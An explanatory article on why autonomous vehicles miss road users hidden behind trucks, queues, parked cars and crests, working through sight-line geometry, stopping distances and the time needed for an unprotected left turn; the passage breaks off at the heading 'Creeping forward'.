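# Hidden hazards at intersections and unprotected left turns: why autonomous vehicles collide with road users they cannot see

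## What is an occlusion, and why do unprotected left turns expose a car to it?

An autonomous vehicle uses software to drive and sensors to detect its surroundings. It can respond only to what those sensors detect, and nearly all of them need a clear line of sight.

For example, in a country that drives on the right, an autonomous car might be waiting at a green light to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic. A delivery truck faces it in the opposite left-turn lane, also waiting to turn. The car's sensors cover the nearest stretch of the oncoming lanes, which is empty, but the truck hides the rest. In the hidden part, a motorcycle is approaching on the same green light, and its rider intends to go straight through the intersection.

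An occlusion occurs when an object blocks a sensor's line of sight to a place or road user. The blocking object, here the truck, is called the occluder. The turning car is the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose view and decisions are under discussion. Its field of view is the area its sensors can observe at a given moment, and the truck makes that area much smaller.

The University of Kentucky's *Positive Offset Turn Lanes* explains that opposing left-turn lanes typically sit directly across from one another, so a vehicle waiting in one can obstruct the view from the other. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Dedicated Left- and Right-Turn Lanes at Intersections* gives the same warning. Human drivers have the same problem there.

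### What the sensors do, and what happens to their data

The main sensors on most driverless cars are cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record color and fine detail, so they can read signs and traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to build a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. The spinning dome on a Waymo car contains a lidar sensor (Theresa, 2026, *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?*). Radar uses radio waves in a similar way. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed well and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

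Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a car needs cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla relies on cameras alone, a contrast Waymo's co-chief executive drew in a speech covered in Prior's *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's (NASDAQ: TSLA) Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach* (2026). This dispute has little bearing on the motorcycle hidden behind the truck. The side of the truck blocks light and laser pulses, and although radar works through fog, metal reflects radio waves. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, says in MIT CSAIL's *Better autonomous “reasoning” at tricky intersections*, "Cameras and other sensors require line of sight."

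Waymo's cars also carry a detailed stored map, which helps a little because it shows that the oncoming lanes continue behind the truck, but it can't show whether anyone is in them.

Software turns all this into driving in roughly three steps. Perception finds, identifies and tracks the objects around the car. Prediction forecasts where each one will go over the next few seconds. Planning, done by software called the planner, picks a path and a speed. Companies no longer always build these steps as separate programs. Waymo, for example, has replaced many specialized modules with fewer, larger models, plus an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But each step still depends on the one before it.

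When a motorcycle is hidden from the car's sensors, the perception system has no data on it, so the prediction system can't forecast its path and the planner's list of road users doesn't include it. The car can therefore pull out in front of the rider even when all three systems work as designed.

Another weakness of the list is that it looks the same whether the sensors have scanned a lane and found it empty or couldn't see the lane. To tell these situations apart, the software has to keep track of which areas the sensors can see. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to do this with lidar. A neural network first detects the objects in the scene. The software then traces straight lines outward from the sensor until they hit something, a technique called ray casting. Any ground that the lines don't reach, and that no known object occupies,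 counts as unobserved.

### Four failures that look alike

A car and a motorcycle can collide for several different reasons, which can look much the same from the outside or in a short crash report. Keeping the junction fixed and changing one detail at a time helps to tell them apart.

An occlusion is a blocked line of sight. Here, the truck hides the rider from every sensor on the car, however good the sensors are.

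Even without the truck in the way, the car's sensors could not make out the motorcycle if it were much farther up the road, beyond sensor range. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019) point out in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that lidar and cameras both struggle past a certain distance because their range, sensitivity and resolution are limited.

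If the motorcycle is closer and there is still no truck, it is in view and appears in both the camera images and the lidar echoes. The software can still fail to detect it, perhaps because its headlight blends into the lights of a car behind.

Finally, prediction can fail even when perception works. The system may track the motorcycle's position and speed, notice that it is slowing, and forecast that it will stop or turn off, but the motorcycle continues straight. Left turns are prone to this error. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on improving driving models together with their training data, includes a question and answer about this case. An oncoming vehicle that slows during another car's left turn may be slowing for its own turn or for a queue, and it could accelerate again.

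Only the rider behind the truck is occluded. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training data may fix missed detections, and a better lidar extends the car's detection range, but neither lets the car see a rider behind a truck.

Researchers do not always define occlusion this strictly, though Yu and colleagues do treat it and sensor range as separate causes of a limited view. McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, count road beyond the sensors' range as occluded but treat missed detections separately. In their model, the car never gets an observation from a blocked stretch of road, whereas it usually, but not always, detects a vehicle in plain view. Wang and colleagues define occlusion as any area outside the field of view. These broad definitions work for predicting what might come out of an unobserved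 stretch of road, because the reason it is unobserved hardly matters there, but that reason matters a good deal in explaining why a particular collision happened.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) isolates occlusion from other failures by assuming that the car correctly detects and tracks everything within its line of sight. It divides road users into seen and hidden, and anyone can move between the two groups as the scene changes. On a real street, occlusion is hard to separate from failures of detection and tracking. When a motorcycle comes out from behind a truck, its front wheel appears first, then part of the rider, and the software may need a few more moments of data before it registers a motorcycle. During that delay the motorcycle is no longer hidden, but the car still has nothing to react to.

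### Turning left without a green arrow

A green arrow protects a left turn because oncoming vehicles face a red light while it shows. An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without that arrow. (Where people drive on the left, the equivalent is a right turn.) Traffic engineers often call such turns "permissive". The Texas Department of Transportation's *Modes of Operation* describes them as turns that drivers make on a plain green light, or on certain flashing arrows, after yielding to pedestrians and oncoming traffic.

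*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) catalogs 21 driving behaviors that an automated car needs and gives the unprotected left turn the highest safety load. The ranking reflects how much the car must handle at once, not how often it crashes. The car has to judge oncoming traffic, watch the crosswalks for pedestrians, obey the signal and right-of-way rules, and stay stable through the curve.

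The danger concentrates at conflict points. The Federal Highway Administration uses this term for any place where paths separate, cross or join, but here it means only a place where the paths of two road users cross. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's *C62 Guidance* explains that designers try to have few conflict points because somebody has to act to avoid a collision at each one. The turning car in the opening scene has one conflict point in each of the two oncoming lanes, and more where its path crosses the crosswalk on the side street.

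Under section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver turning left must yield to vehicles from the opposite direction that are close enough to be a hazard "at any time during the turning movement". The rule has no exception for vehicles the driver couldn't see. Justia's *CACI No. 704. Left Turns*, a page on California's jury instructions, quotes a 1990 appeal ruling on drivers who turn across several lanes when only some of the oncoming vehicles have yielded. Such a driver must check again before crossing each further open lane. This is difficult because a vehicle that has stopped to yield often hides the next lane.

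The same section of the code also requires approaching drivers to let the turning driver proceed once that driver has yielded and signaled. Nyberg and colleagues add that everyone has a duty of care regardless of the right-of-way rules. The legal position after a collision may therefore be less clear than the yielding rule suggests, but this does little to help a planner decide whether to go.

The planner needs a gap between oncoming vehicles that is long enough to drive through. To judge one, it must estimate when the near vehicle will have passed and when the following one will arrive. The car can see the near vehicle, but the truck hides the following one, so the car can only establish that the lane is clear as far as its sensors reach. The actual gap may be that long or much longer. McGill and colleagues note that methods based on estimating gaps do well when there are no occlusions and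 the car can observe everything, but neither condition holds here because the truck blocks the car's view.

According to Yu and colleagues, human drivers handle a blocked view by leaning forward, letting the car roll slightly ahead to see past the obstruction, and waiting to turn until the gap is clearly large enough. An automated car can also creep forward to see better, but this brings it closer to the conflict point and reduces its safety margin.

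### Exposure and the reaction window

Exposure is the moment when a hidden road user first becomes visible to the ego vehicle. It can happen because the motorcycle rides past the end of the truck or because the car rolls forward. It can also happen when the occluder moves. *DriveFoundry* includes the case where the leading oncoming vehicle turns away and a second vehicle or a two-wheeler may emerge from behind it into the car's path. The truck's departure is a bad cue for starting the turn because it clears the view and reveals the danger at the same time.

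The reaction window is the time between exposure and contact if nobody reacts. In that time, the car must detect the motorcycle, predict that it is on a collision course, choose to brake or steer, and then slow down. A window long enough for braking alone may be too short for the whole sequence.

The rider can't see the car either, because the truck blocks the view both ways, so neither can begin to respond to the other until about the same moment. This is a large part of why an occluded left turn is worse than an ordinary misjudged one, where the oncoming driver can often see the mistake developing and slow down.

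### Four-way stops and parked vehicles

A four-way stop has a stop sign on every approach and no traffic signal. In California the vehicle that arrives first goes first, according to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, and if two arrive together, section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code requires the driver on the left to yield to the one on the right. Taking turns this way depends on road users being able to see one another. A van on one approach can hide a car that arrived earlier, and a cyclist following close behind a truck can stay out of sight until the truck has cleared the junction. Vehicles that have fully stopped move more slowly than traffic on a through road, but a car taking what seems to be its turn will be pulling away just as the cyclist appears. Nyberg and colleagues cite a February 2024 collision in which a Waymo car struck a cyclist behind a delivery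 truck at a San Francisco intersection.

A row of parked vehicles can hide a person from a passing car even where there is no junction and the car is not turning. The person is typically on foot, between two cars or in front of a van, and can step out anywhere along the row, so a map cannot mark the conflict point in advance as it can where two lanes cross. The pedestrian may come into view only a step or two from the car's path. The problem is more serious when a vehicle has stopped in the road. The California DMV tells drivers not to pass a vehicle stopped at a crosswalk, because it may be hiding the pedestrian it stopped for.

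## How do trucks, parked cars and crossing traffic block the view?

An occluder, such as a parked truck, hides the ground behind it much as an object near a lamp casts a shadow. Light and laser pulses travel in straight lines, so lines drawn from the sensor past the occluder's corners mark the edges of the hidden area.

### Casting rays past the corners

*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022), a paper on inferring which exit other vehicles are heading for, describes how to calculate the area an obstacle hides from an autonomous vehicle. The software represents the scene from above, with every car and building as a polygon. It draws lines from the center of the autonomous vehicle to the obstacle's corners, keeps the two lines with the widest angle between them, and extends both to a length of 100 m. The area between these lines and beyond the obstacle's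 corners counts as hidden, as does everything more than 100 m away, the assumed limit of the sensors' range.

The shadow widens with distance from the sensor. If a flat-fronted truck 2.5 m wide stands 12 m from the sensor, its shadow is 5 m wide at 24 m and 10 m wide at 48 m. Moving the truck to 6 m or doubling its width would double the width of the shadow at both distances. For a truck of width w at distance d, and a view that reaches R meters ahead, the shadow covers w(R² − d²)/(2d). With R at 100 m, the area is about 1,030 square meters for the truck at 12 m and 2,080 at 6 m, including the ground under the truck.

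Researchers differ on how much of a road user must be exposed for it to count as visible. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds test scenes from recorded traffic, casts rays from a sensor 2.3 m above the road with a range of 80 m. It counts a road user as visible once rays reach any part of it in three consecutive frames, a tenth of a second apart. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) treats a vehicle as hidden if fewer than three rays hit its outline, and sends more rays toward nearby vehicles to imitate how human drivers spread their attention. Under rules like these, a vehicle can count as visible when only the corner of its bumper is exposed, and the rules leave out the extra time that real perception software may need.

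### The truck in the opposing turn lane

In the left turn with the delivery truck, the front of the truck is 12 m ahead of the sensor and spans from directly ahead to 2.5 m left. The center of the oncoming lane is 5 m left. The line of sight past the truck's outer front corner moves 2.5 m left in 12 m, so it reaches the lane's center 24 m ahead, and the truck hides the lane beyond that. The car's path crosses the lane at a conflict point 6 m ahead, which leaves about 18 m of visible lane beyond it. A motorcycle at city speed covers that distance in under two seconds. The truck's length makes no difference because its side runs straight back while the line of sight angles away from it.

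Rolling forward makes the view worse. After 4 m the corner is only 8 m from the sensor, so the truck fills a wider angle and the line of sight meets the lane 16 m ahead, or 20 m from the starting point. Moving 1 m left instead extends the view to 32 m, because the corner is then 1.5 m to the left and the lane's center 4 m to the left.

| Sensor's position | Lane visible to (from the starting point) | Visible beyond the conflict point |
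|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 m | 18 m |
| 4 m forward | 20 m | 14 m |
| 1 m left | 32 m | 26 m |
| 4 m forward and 1 m left | about 25 m | about 19 m |
| 2 m left | 72 m | 66 m |

A car that begins its turn moves forward and left at the same time, and in the fourth row of the table the two effects almost cancel out. The gain from moving left rises steeply, and at 2.5 m the truck no longer blocks the sensor's view. But a car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has only about 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it usually can't move that far left without starting to turn.

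These distances are for the center of the lane, and wider road users come into view farther away. A 1.9 m wide car in the middle of the oncoming lane would show its outer front corner at about 29 m. A motorcycle 0.8 m wide would first show at about 26 m, or at about 21 m if the rider kept a meter closer to the truck's side of the lane. Small errors in the truck's outline also affect the calculation. If the software places the truck's corner 20 cm too far right, it calculates a view of 26 m when the true figure is 24 m.

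### Six common patterns

The truck in the example is facing the turning driver and waiting to make its own left turn. The layout has what road engineers call a negative offset, meaning the turning driver sees the opposing turn lane to the left of straight ahead. A study for the National Academies used cameras in ordinary drivers' cars to record nearly 3,500 events at 47 intersections. It estimated that the critical gap, the length of gap in oncoming traffic that drivers are as likely to take as to refuse, was 2 seconds longer when an opposing left-turner restricted the view. Drivers at negative-offset lanes waited for longer gaps on average, but they also seemed more likely to leave little time between their turn and the next oncoming vehicle.

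Engineers usually address this by building the sideways shift from the truck example into the road. The Federal Highway Administration's *Intersections*, a chapter of a handbook on designing roads for older users, recommends placing each left-turn lane at least 4 feet (1.2 m) to the left of the opposing one, and 5.5 feet (1.7 m) where heavy trucks are likely. If a sensor in the middle of its lane faces a 2.5 m wide truck directly opposite, the truck's edge is 1.25 m to the sensor's left. A 1.7 m shift puts that edge about 0.4 m to the sensor's right, so the truck no longer blocks the view of the oncoming lanes.

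A closer occluder also hides more of the oncoming lane. Czarnecki (2026), in *Public Crash Video Evidence for Adapting Euro NCAP Intersection Scenarios*, analyzed 100 videos of intersection crashes in the United States and Canada. In one, recorded near Minneapolis, a school bus waiting in the middle of the junction to turn left stood about 10 m from a car turning left from the other side. The oncoming driver couldn't see that car until it came out from behind the bus. At its stop line, the bus would have been about 40 m from the car. With the lane positions of the truck example, an occluder 10 m ahead leaves 20 m of lane in view and one 40 m ahead leaves 80 m. But in six of the nine obstructed collisions of this type, the obstruction was at the stop line, so a distant occluder doesn't guarantee an adequate view.

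In a second pattern, which Kahn and colleagues call "tagging on", a driver follows a truck through a left turn. The follower can't see the oncoming lane and takes the truck's progress as a sign that the way is clear. An oncoming driver sees only a truck that will soon be out of the way, and may speed up. The truck also blocks more of the view as it turns, because a 10 m truck hides an area four times as wide from the side as from behind at the same distance. Tagging on accounted for 69 of the 80 collisions in their simulations, but Kahn and colleagues chose where to insert the occluding vehicles, so this share doesn't measure how common the behavior is on real roads.

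A stopped queue in the next lane can hide most of the crossing lane from a car going straight until the car is within a few meters of the front of the queue. Suppose the first car in a line of waiting left-turners has its front corner 2 m to the left of the sensor's path, and the crossing lane lies 6 m beyond that corner. From 10 m before the corner, the sensor can see only 3.2 m to the left along the crossing lane. It can see 4.4 m from 5 m away and 14 m from 1 m away.

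Czarnecki found obstructions in 24 of the 41 crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths. Tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer program for rating car safety, leave 21 or 24 m between the edge of the obstruction and the crossing vehicle's path. In 12 of the obstructed crashes the gap was much smaller, mainly because queues in turn lanes reached the stop line. Widening the gap in the queue example from 6 m to 21 m more than doubles the view from 5 m before the corner, to about 10 m. Ten of the 12 crashes with small gaps involved a driver running a red light. Where traffic formed the obstruction, about half of the struck cars were driving past the queue, and the rest were pulling away from the stop line. These were crashes between human drivers, and Czarnecki warns that uploaded videos are a small and possibly skewed sample.

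Queues also hide smaller road users, such as a cyclist who crosses between the stopped cars. At side roads, a vehicle in the main road's right-turn lane can block the view of a driver waiting to pull out, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

A double-parked vehicle blocks its lane and hides the oncoming lane that a following car must use to pass. The following car sees more of the oncoming lane if it waits farther back. If the parked vehicle is 2.5 m wide and directly ahead, and the center of the oncoming lane is 3.5 m to the left, a car 12 m back sees about 34 m of that lane, while a car 4 m back sees only about 11 m.

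The double-parked vehicle also hides anyone about to step out from in front of it. Suppose the ego vehicle will pass with the side of a van 2 m to the right of its sensor, leaving a gap of about 1 m between the vehicles. From 20 m back, the van hides a person standing half a meter beyond it until that person is within 5 cm of the line of the van's side. Approaching slowly hardly changes where the person comes into view, but it shortens the distance the car needs to stop. Passing a meter wider doubles the gap but takes the car farther into the oncoming lane.

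*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) uses the same geometry to set a speed limit that changes as the car moves. The method takes the hidden spot closest to the car's path, checks whether a pedestrian there could step out before the front of the car passes, and sets a speed that avoids the collision. The result depends on the pedestrian's assumed height and walking speed. People who are lower to the ground are more easily hidden, and one of Czarnecki's videos shows a car hitting a wheelchair user whom another vehicle had hidden completely.

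Rolling forward helps a car see past a corner building. If the building's corner is 10 m ahead and 4 m to the right, and the center of the crossing lane is 14 m ahead, the sensor can at first see 5.6 m to the right along that lane. After the car has rolled 8 m, it can see 12 m, and once the sensor is level with the corner, the building no longer blocks any of the lane. As the car advances, its line of sight to a corner swings outward. This reveals more road past the building, which is on the outer side of its corner, but hides more road behind the truck, which is on the inner side.

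The sensor may be a long way behind the bumper. On a car 4.9 m long with a sensor in the middle of the roof, the nose is about 2.4 m ahead of the sensor. When the sensor is level with the building, the nose has just entered the crossing lane.

The last pattern is a crest in the road, which hides whatever lies beyond it and below the line of sight that just grazes the top. Kahn and colleagues list road elevation among the causes of blocked views, but a calculation that flattens the scene into polygons leaves it out. On a crest with a radius of curvature r, a sensor at height h can see the road surface up to about √(2rh) away, and an object's own height adds a second distance of the same form. With a radius of 300 m, a sensor 2.3 m up can see the top of an object 1.2 m tall from about 64 m. A driver whose eyes are 1.1 m up can see it from about 53 m.

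### Fixed and moving occluders

Buildings and hills don't move, so a car can prepare for them. Yu and colleagues point out that software can work out the visible area from a map, the car's position and the sensors' specifications, before any sensor data come in. Doing this along a planned route would show where a building will block the view, so the planner could slow the car in advance. Czarnecki classes parked vehicles as static too, as do Kahn and colleagues, but a stored map won't show a van that parked ten minutes ago.

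A moving occlusion occurs when one road user blocks another's view of a third, which can happen anywhere and begin and end within seconds. Kahn and colleagues counted 1,534 such situations in recordings of more than 3,500 vehicles at one busy Canadian intersection. When they simulated these situations with model drivers who ignored hidden space, only two led to a collision. Ma and colleagues searched recorded Waymo drives for places where they could insert a vehicle on a hidden crossing path, and found such a place in 13.4% of attempts. Traffic therefore blocks views routinely, but the combinations that end in a crash are rare and hard to collect from recordings.

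How long someone stays hidden also depends on whether the obstruction is moving. A vehicle driving past a building eventually comes out from behind it, but a cyclist riding alongside a truck at the same speed may stay hidden for most of the way across a junction.

*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) groups hidden stretches of lane by their cause: static obstacles, moving obstacles or the limit of the sensors' range. It also separates bounded stretches, where the car can see both ends, from unbounded ones, where it can see only one. If the car can see the lane up to 24 m and again from 40 m, the hidden 16 m has room for only a few vehicles. When the far end is out of sight, the car can't use the length of the hidden stretch to limit how many vehicles might be there.

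The University of Waterloo in Canada has produced the most systematic classification of moving occlusions. An early version, in the thesis *Dynamic-Occlusion-Aware Risk Identification for Autonomous Vehicles Using Hypergames*, sorted collisions into left and right turns, and into "tagging-on" and "reveal" cases. Dykhne (2024) developed the later scheme in *Automated Generation of Dynamic Occlusion-Caused Collisions*, and *Generating Occlusion-Caused Collision Test Scenarios* presents it as a chart of 23 patterns.

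The chart sorts situations by how the two vehicles that might collide are positioned relative to each other, and by where the occluding vehicle is relative to those two. The columns for the first include "cross", "merge", "diverge" and "sequential", which presumably means one vehicle following another. The motorcycle behind the delivery truck and the driver following a turning truck both involve crossing paths, but the delivery truck faces the turning car, while the other truck is ahead of the car, going the same way.

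This chart is more useful for testing than a list of crash types because it shows which combinations nobody has tried yet, and the Waterloo group uses it to generate test scenarios. It covers only conflicts between two vehicles where a third blocks the view. It leaves out corner buildings, crests and pedestrians between parked cars, and it doesn't show how often each pattern occurs.

### What sensor placement and radar can change

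A high sensor can look over low occluders. Suppose a sensor 2.3 m above the road looks across a parked car 1.5 m tall, and the far edge of the car's roof is 10 m away. One meter behind that edge, the line of sight is still 1.4 m above the ground. The head of an adult 1.7 m tall shows above it, but a child 1.1 m tall is completely hidden unless the child stands more than 5 m behind the car. The extra height doesn't help when the occluder is a delivery truck taller than the sensor, so the 24 m in the truck example is the same for a roof sensor and a bumper sensor directly below it.

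Moving the sensor forward or sideways on the car's body helps more, though the gains amount to a few meters. In the truck example, a sensor at the car's left front corner, 0.9 m to the left of the roof unit and 2 m ahead of it, would see the oncoming lane to about 28 m without the car moving. At a corner building, a sensor in the front bumper would see the whole crossing lane with the car 2.4 m farther back.

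Because of height and placement, an obstacle can also block the view differently in each direction, as Kahn and colleagues note. A roof sensor may detect a rider's helmet above a parked car, while the rider can see only the sensor's housing.

Radar can pick up useful echoes by indirect routes, which cameras and lidar mostly cannot. Its radio waves can bounce off the road beneath one vehicle and return from another ahead of it, or reflect off a wall and reach around a corner. Radar also measures speed directly, so a moving road user stands out from stationary clutter even when the echo is faint.

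Radar can detect a hidden road user indirectly only if a wall or gap is in the right place, and each bounce weakens the signal. An echo that bounces off a wall also seems to come from behind it, at the mirror image of the road user's true position, so the software needs the wall's location to work out where the road user is. An indirect echo can give a planner a reason to wait, but a missing echo can't confirm that the lane behind the truck is empty, since a motorcycle may have reflected too little of the signal back.

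## How much time does a hidden hazard leave?

When a hidden road user comes into view, a car can avoid a collision by stopping short of the conflict point or by clearing it before the other road user arrives. Whether it can do either depends on speeds, delays and the length of road in view.

### Stopping within the view

During the delay t between exposure and the start of braking, a car keeps moving at its original speed v and covers a distance vt. Braking at a steady rate a then takes a further v²/(2a). The stopping distance d is the sum:

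d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) stops in about 5 m, covering 1.5 m before the brakes act and 3.6 m while braking. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s) it needs about 10 m. The stopping distance roughly doubles, although the speed rises by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a clear distance d:

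v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Delay and braking rate | Stopping distance from 17 mph | Stopping distance from 25 mph | Top speed with 10 m in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, 8 m/s² (dry road) | 5 m | 10 m | 25 mph |
| 0.2 s, 4 m/s² (wet road) | 9 m | 18 m | 18 mph |
| 1.0 s, 8 m/s² (slow system) | 11 m | 19 m | 16 mph |
| 1.3 s, 6.9 m/s² (average driver in an emergency) | 14 m | 24 m | 13 mph |
| 2.5 s, 3.4 m/s² (road-design rule) | 27 m | 46 m | 7 mph |

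The top row is optimistic because it allows the software little time to register a partly visible road user. At these speeds, an extra 0.8 s of delay adds about as much stopping distance as a wet road.

In recordings of US crashes and near-crashes, drivers took an average of 1.3 s to react, and in urban areas they braked at an average of 22.8 ft/s² (6.9 m/s²) (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025, *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*).

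Estimates of how much a wet road affects braking vary. According to *Driving in adverse weather conditions* in The Highway Code, Britain's official rules for road users, stopping distances at least double in the wet. Halving the braking rate, as in the table, comes close to that. But in one set of track tests that Savolainen and colleagues summarize, drivers who expected to brake averaged 0.53 g on a dry straight and 0.49 g on a wet one, in cars without anti-lock brakes. Drivers often don't use all the grip a dry road offers, so a wet road could reduce braking more for a computer that brakes at 8 m/s².

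The last row gives the rule engineers use to lay out roads. *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance*, in the Texas Department of Transportation's design manual, assumes a reaction time of 2.5 s and a braking rate that about 90 percent of drivers exceed. For 25 mph, it rounds the stopping distance up to 155 feet (47 m), nearly five times what the quick automated car needs. Savolainen and colleagues propose 2.2 s and harder braking on low-speed urban roads, which would shorten the distance to 130 feet (40 m). The Federal Highway Administration advises engineers to provide stopping sight distance on every road and street. Engineers can keep new buildings and bends from shortening the view, but they cannot keep a van from later parking in the way.

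Britain's advice to drivers also applies to the van. Drivers should be able to "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear", as Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Stopping Distances* puts it.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated what happens when a car breaks that rule. The car aimed for 15 m/s on a road where a crest cut its view from 50 m to 15 m. It braked at up to 5 m/s² after a 0.2 s planning cycle, so it needed 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s and could stop within 15 m only from about 11 m/s or less. With a planner that ignored the hidden road, the car hit a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Adding a last-moment safety check prevented the collision but made the car brake hard whether or not a vehicle was there. With a planner that predicted the shrinking view, the car slowed down early and could still stop.

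### When the hazard is moving

If the hazard is stationary, a car can avoid it as long as it can stop within the distance it can see. In the worst case, the object is just beyond the last visible meter of road, and the car stops before reaching it.

An approaching vehicle covers part of the visible distance itself, which leaves less room to stop. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a lane too narrow for both, each doing 25 mph. If both brake as in the top row of the table, they need 20 m between them to avoid a collision. If only one brakes, it takes 1.6 s to stop, and the other car covers 18 m in that time. The braking car therefore needs 28 m to stop before contact, and the other car will still hit it unless its driver reacts.

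A person stepping out from behind a parked van crosses the car's path instead of moving along it. If the car passes with 1 m of clearance and the person walks at 1.5 m/s, they enter its path 0.67 s after becoming visible. At 25 mph, the car travels 7.5 m in that time. If it is closer than 7.5 m when the person appears, its front passes before they reach its path, though they may still walk into its side. If it is more than 10 m away, it can stop. Between those distances, it can neither pass first nor stop in time. From 8 m away, with full braking, it hits the person at about 13 mph.

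This danger band disappears at about 17 mph, where the distance the car covers in 0.67 s and its stopping distance are both about 5 m. For any time T between exposure and the person's arrival in the car's path, the band disappears when

v ≤ 2a(T − t)

The result is very sensitive to T. A child running at 3 m/s covers the 1 m in 0.33 s, which brings the limit below 5 mph. Few drivers pass parked vans that slowly, and an autonomous taxi that did so along every row of parked cars would be almost useless. Leaving more room when passing helps more than slowing by a few miles an hour, because it lengthens T.

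Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, found a similar band for a car that turns left at 15 mph and first sees a pedestrian when the crosswalk is 4 m ahead. If the pedestrian is walking at 2 m/s and is between 0.55 and 2.07 m from the center of the car's path, neither braking nor speeding up can prevent a conflict. The calculation assumes that the car reacts instantly but brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

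### The view a left turn needs

A car turning left across traffic needs to see far enough up the oncoming lane that a vehicle just out of sight can't arrive before the turn is finished. The distance is the oncoming vehicle's speed multiplied by the time the turn takes. A car that starts at speed u, accelerates at g and has to travel L meters to get its rear bumper clear takes

T = (√(u² + 2gL) − u)/g

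A car that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 3.9 s to cover the 15 m of the turn. An oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s (34 mph) travels 58 m in that time. If the car is rolling at 2 m/s when it commits, the turn takes 3.0 s and the car needs 45 m of clear lane. In the delivery truck example, the car can see only 18 m of lane beyond the conflict point, which the oncoming vehicle covers in 1.2 s.

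A motorcycle at the edge of that view is not in danger, because it passes the conflict point after 1.2 s, when the turning car has barely moved. If the car's nose reaches the oncoming lane after 4 m, it gets there 2.0 s into the turn. The riders in danger are therefore those between 30 and 58 m away when the car sets off, and the truck hides all of them.

Changing the assumptions changes the required view as follows, for a start from rest:

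| Situation | Time gap | View needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of 2 m/s², oncoming vehicle at 15 m/s | 3.9 s | 58 m |
| Average human driver's acceleration, 1.46 m/s² | 4.5 s | 68 m |
| 1 s between the last look and moving off | 4.9 s | 73 m |
| Oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s (45 mph) | 3.9 s | 77 m |
| Texas design rule for two oncoming lanes, at 15 m/s | 6.0 s | 90 m |

When an approaching vehicle is speeding, the turning car needs to see farther, and the vehicle covers the 18 m the car can see in only 0.9 s. Rain matters less for the turn itself, because an acceleration of 2 m/s² is gentle enough for a wet road, but it lengthens the braking distance if the turn goes wrong.

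The figure of 1.46 m/s² comes from the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025). The design rule, in TxDOT's *13.5.6 Case F-Left turns from the major road*, allows a passenger car 5.5 s to cross one oncoming lane from a stop, plus 0.5 s for each extra lane. Single-unit trucks get 6.5 s and combination trucks 7.5 s for one lane. Engineers multiply this time by the road's design speed to get a distance.

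These gaps are generous partly because road designers want to do more than prevent crashes. TxDOT's *13.5 Intersection Sight Distance* explains that the longer distances at stop-controlled junctions let drivers on the minor road wait for a chance to go without forcing anyone on the major road to stop.

Human drivers often turn with less time. The National Academies reports that when drivers turned into gaps shorter than 10 s, the approaching drivers slowed by a median of 31 percent. Many ordinary turns therefore work because the approaching driver slows down, but a rider hidden behind a truck can't respond to the turning car until the truck is out of the way.

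### Why braking halfway can be worse

Starting the turn and braking if something appears can leave the car in a rider's path. Suppose the motorcycle is 50 m from the conflict point, doing 15 m/s, when the car sets off. The truck still hides all but about 18 m of the lane, so the rider comes into view after 2.1 s. By then the car is doing 4.3 m/s and its nose is half a meter into the lane. With the same 0.2 s delay and 8 m/s² braking as before, it stops with its nose 2.8 m into the 3.5 m lane. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² instead of braking, it has covered less than 12 of its 15 m when the rider arrives.

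The rider can't do much either. With an average reaction time of 1.3 s, a rider at that speed covers the whole 18 m before braking.

Shetty and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a car that turns past a queue of opposing left-turners. Oncoming drivers first see the car when they are 12 m from where the paths cross. Even if they react quickly, in 0.7 s, and brake at 4 m/s², they can stop in time only from 17 mph or less. With a more typical reaction time of 1.5 s, the limit falls to about 12 mph.

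They then let the turning car respond too. It follows a curve of 9 m radius at 10 mph while an oncoming vehicle approaches at 25 mph. If the two come into view of each other before the car has gone about 4.3 m along the curve, the car can stop short. If they come into view after about 7.3 m, it can get clear by accelerating. In the 3 m between, neither braking nor accelerating guarantees safety. The calculation leaves out swerving, which might well let a real driver avoid some of these collisions.

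A car that stops without being hit is still in the oncoming lane, with more traffic hidden behind the truck and perhaps a signal about to change. McGill and colleagues therefore built their controller to finish any turn it begins, speeding up if necessary, rather than stop inside the intersection. With this design, the important decision is whether to enter the intersection.

### Creeping forward

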